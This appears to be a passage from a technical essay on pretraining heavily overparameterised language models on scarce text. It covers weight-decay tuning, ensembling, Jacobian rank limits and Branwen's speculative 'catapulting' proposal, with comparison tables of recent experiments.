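Pretraining becomes overparameterised when text is scarce enough. Kim and colleagues studied this case because computing power for pretraining is growing about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text is growing by only 3%. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. The largest model has 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's ratio recommends for that much text, but still only 7 parameters per equation.

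With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes or too many parameters made the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) rise while the training loss kept falling. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value, and the validation loss now fell steadily with size. With p in billions, it followed

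0.05/p^1.02 + 3.43.

The steady fall matches the result for linear regression, where the peak in test error disappears at the best ridge penalty. But the formula also implies that increasing size alone beyond 1.4 billion parameters would lower the loss by at most about 0.035, the value of the first term at that size.

Averaging separately trained models helped more. Kim and colleagues estimate a limit of 3.17 for large ensembles of large models, against 3.75 for the best model with the usual weight decay. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit. Without extrapolation, the tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the usual method would with 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. Ensembles did best when each member made twice as many passes with half the weight decay, and so overfitted more than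 the best single model. This fits the earlier account of double descent, in which averaging removes much of the error that comes from relying on one arbitrary fit.

Several groups extended these experiments in 2026:

- *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows what happens without strong regularisation. With about two parameters per token, the validation loss was lowest after 16 passes and rose for the remaining 84, ending well above its level after a single pass.
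- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second loss in which the model predicts the next token after some of its input has been randomly hidden. The method improved on strong weight decay alone at every size, and the gain grew from 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that it is worth 1.3 times the text.
- Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, moved the weight decay in the opposite direction, and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. A weighted average of 128 copies beat eight separately trained models at the same total of 256 passes.
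- Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a rule for the best weight decay. Doubling the model's size raises it by about 32%, doubling the number of passes raises it by 58%, and doubling the text lowers it by 45%. Even with this rule, single models got worse at the largest computing budgets, whereas ensembles kept improving.

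The table compares their scale. The losses come from different datasets and setups, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Largest model | Distinct tokens | Parameters per token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 7 | 3.75 with usual weight decay; about 3.47 for the largest tuned model, from the fitted formula |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 100 million | 14 | 3.347 with weight decay; 3.317 with hidden inputs as well |
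| Mandal and colleagues | 1.8 billion | 100 million | 18 | 3.048 for eight separate models; 3.003 for 128 saved copies |
| Baron and colleagues | 398 million in the tuning runs | 100 million | 4 | 3.35 with earlier methods; below 3.20 with tuned ensembles |

These models have enough parameters, by the minimum count, for J to have full row rank, but the best of them do not interpolate. They generalise well because strong weight decay is used to prevent an exact fit to the training data. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero at every step, so training settles where this pull balances the gradient of the loss. The gradient there is not zero, so some training error remains even if J has full row rank.

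The most overparameterised runs are tiny. Bryant and Liu's *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) includes a model with 28.8 million parameters trained on 10,000 tokens of children's stories, or 2,880 parameters per token. With a vocabulary of 2,000, p exceeds the strict count of nk = 20 million equations. But J still cannot have full row rank for all the scores, because the final layer computes them from only 480 numbers per token. The 10,000-by-2,000 table of scores thus has rank at most 480, and by the rank formula for linear networks, J has rank at most 480 × (10,000 + 2,000 − 480), or about 5.5 million. The same limit applies to any language model whose final layer is narrower than its vocabulary, once there are more tokens than units in that layer. For language models, the hypothesis is therefore only plausible with one output per token.

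### Branwen's proposal

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay that Gwern Branwen describes as speculative, goes much further in this direction. It proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words of diverse, heavily filtered text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to very high values and fall again. Branwen expects such a model to memorise little and do badly on most tests for a long time, then reach a distant region of parameter space where it generalises more as people do.

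At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, 10 trillion parameters would mean about 77,000 parameters per token, some 4,000 times the ratio of Mandal and colleagues. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a pass over the text would take only about 1% of the computation used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Storing such a model and finding settings that work would be harder.

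Branwen's main argument is that people's brains have far more connections than language models have parameters, yet people learn language from far less text. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Another argument comes from grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, usually under weight decay, finds a general rule. Nobody has shown that grokking on toy arithmetic carries over to ordinary text.

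Even if the well-conditioning hypothesis held for such a model, it would not support the proposal, because any preference for general rules over memorisation would have to come from the learning rate, the weight decay or the data.

The experiments on scarce text support Branwen's claim that large models can learn from little data if the regularisation is strong enough, but they show no sign of a jump to better generalisation. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts almost no further gain from size, and Mandal and colleagues, who did use a cyclical learning rate, found that copies from very late cycles were individually worse. This is evidence against the proposal, but not decisive evidence, because a formula fitted to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters may fail at 10 trillion.

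Branwen suggests tests that need less compute. One is to train small models on arithmetic and evaluate them only on the hardest problems, such as the 0.1% that existing models get wrong most often. Branwen predicts that some cyclical schedule will make the error on these problems fall faster as training grows, even if the model starts out worse, and that researchers will find a correct arithmetic procedure inside the model. Another test is to check whether a small image classifier trained in this way resists adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause errors.

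Negative results would be hard to interpret, because the essay also predicts that many runs will look like failures until they have trained long enough. A fair test would need to fix the training length and the range of settings in advance.

### Which versions make sense at each stage?

| Stage | Parameters per token | Which versions could hold? | Evidence at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, whole dataset | Usually far below 1 | None | Counting rules them out |
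| Pretraining, one batch | Often thousands | All four, for that batch only | Opposed gradients, but no singular values |
| Full fine-tuning on a small dataset | Often thousands | All four, with pretrained weights as the starting point in version 2 | Tests of kernel behaviour |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | Above or below 1 | All four if above 1, otherwise none | Theory for the kernel regime |
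| Many passes over scarce text | 1 to 18 in the larger experiments | All four, with one output per token | Training and validation losses only |

The choice of data matters, as the example of a single batch shows. A model with 70 billion parameters taking a step on 4 million tokens has 17,500 parameters per equation, so J may well have full row rank on that batch. Training could then fit the batch, but that would disturb the predictions on other text.

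The weaker condition of Liu and colleagues suits the whole pretraining set better because it does not require that a perfect fit exist. The slowdown that Mircea and colleagues found suggests that the condition's lower bound on the gradient becomes weak well before training ends.

None of these experiments on language models reports the smallest singular value of J, so versions 2 to 4 are untested at every stage where they could hold. The easiest place to start testing them is fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, because K is then small enough to compute in full, at the pretrained weights and at intervals during training.
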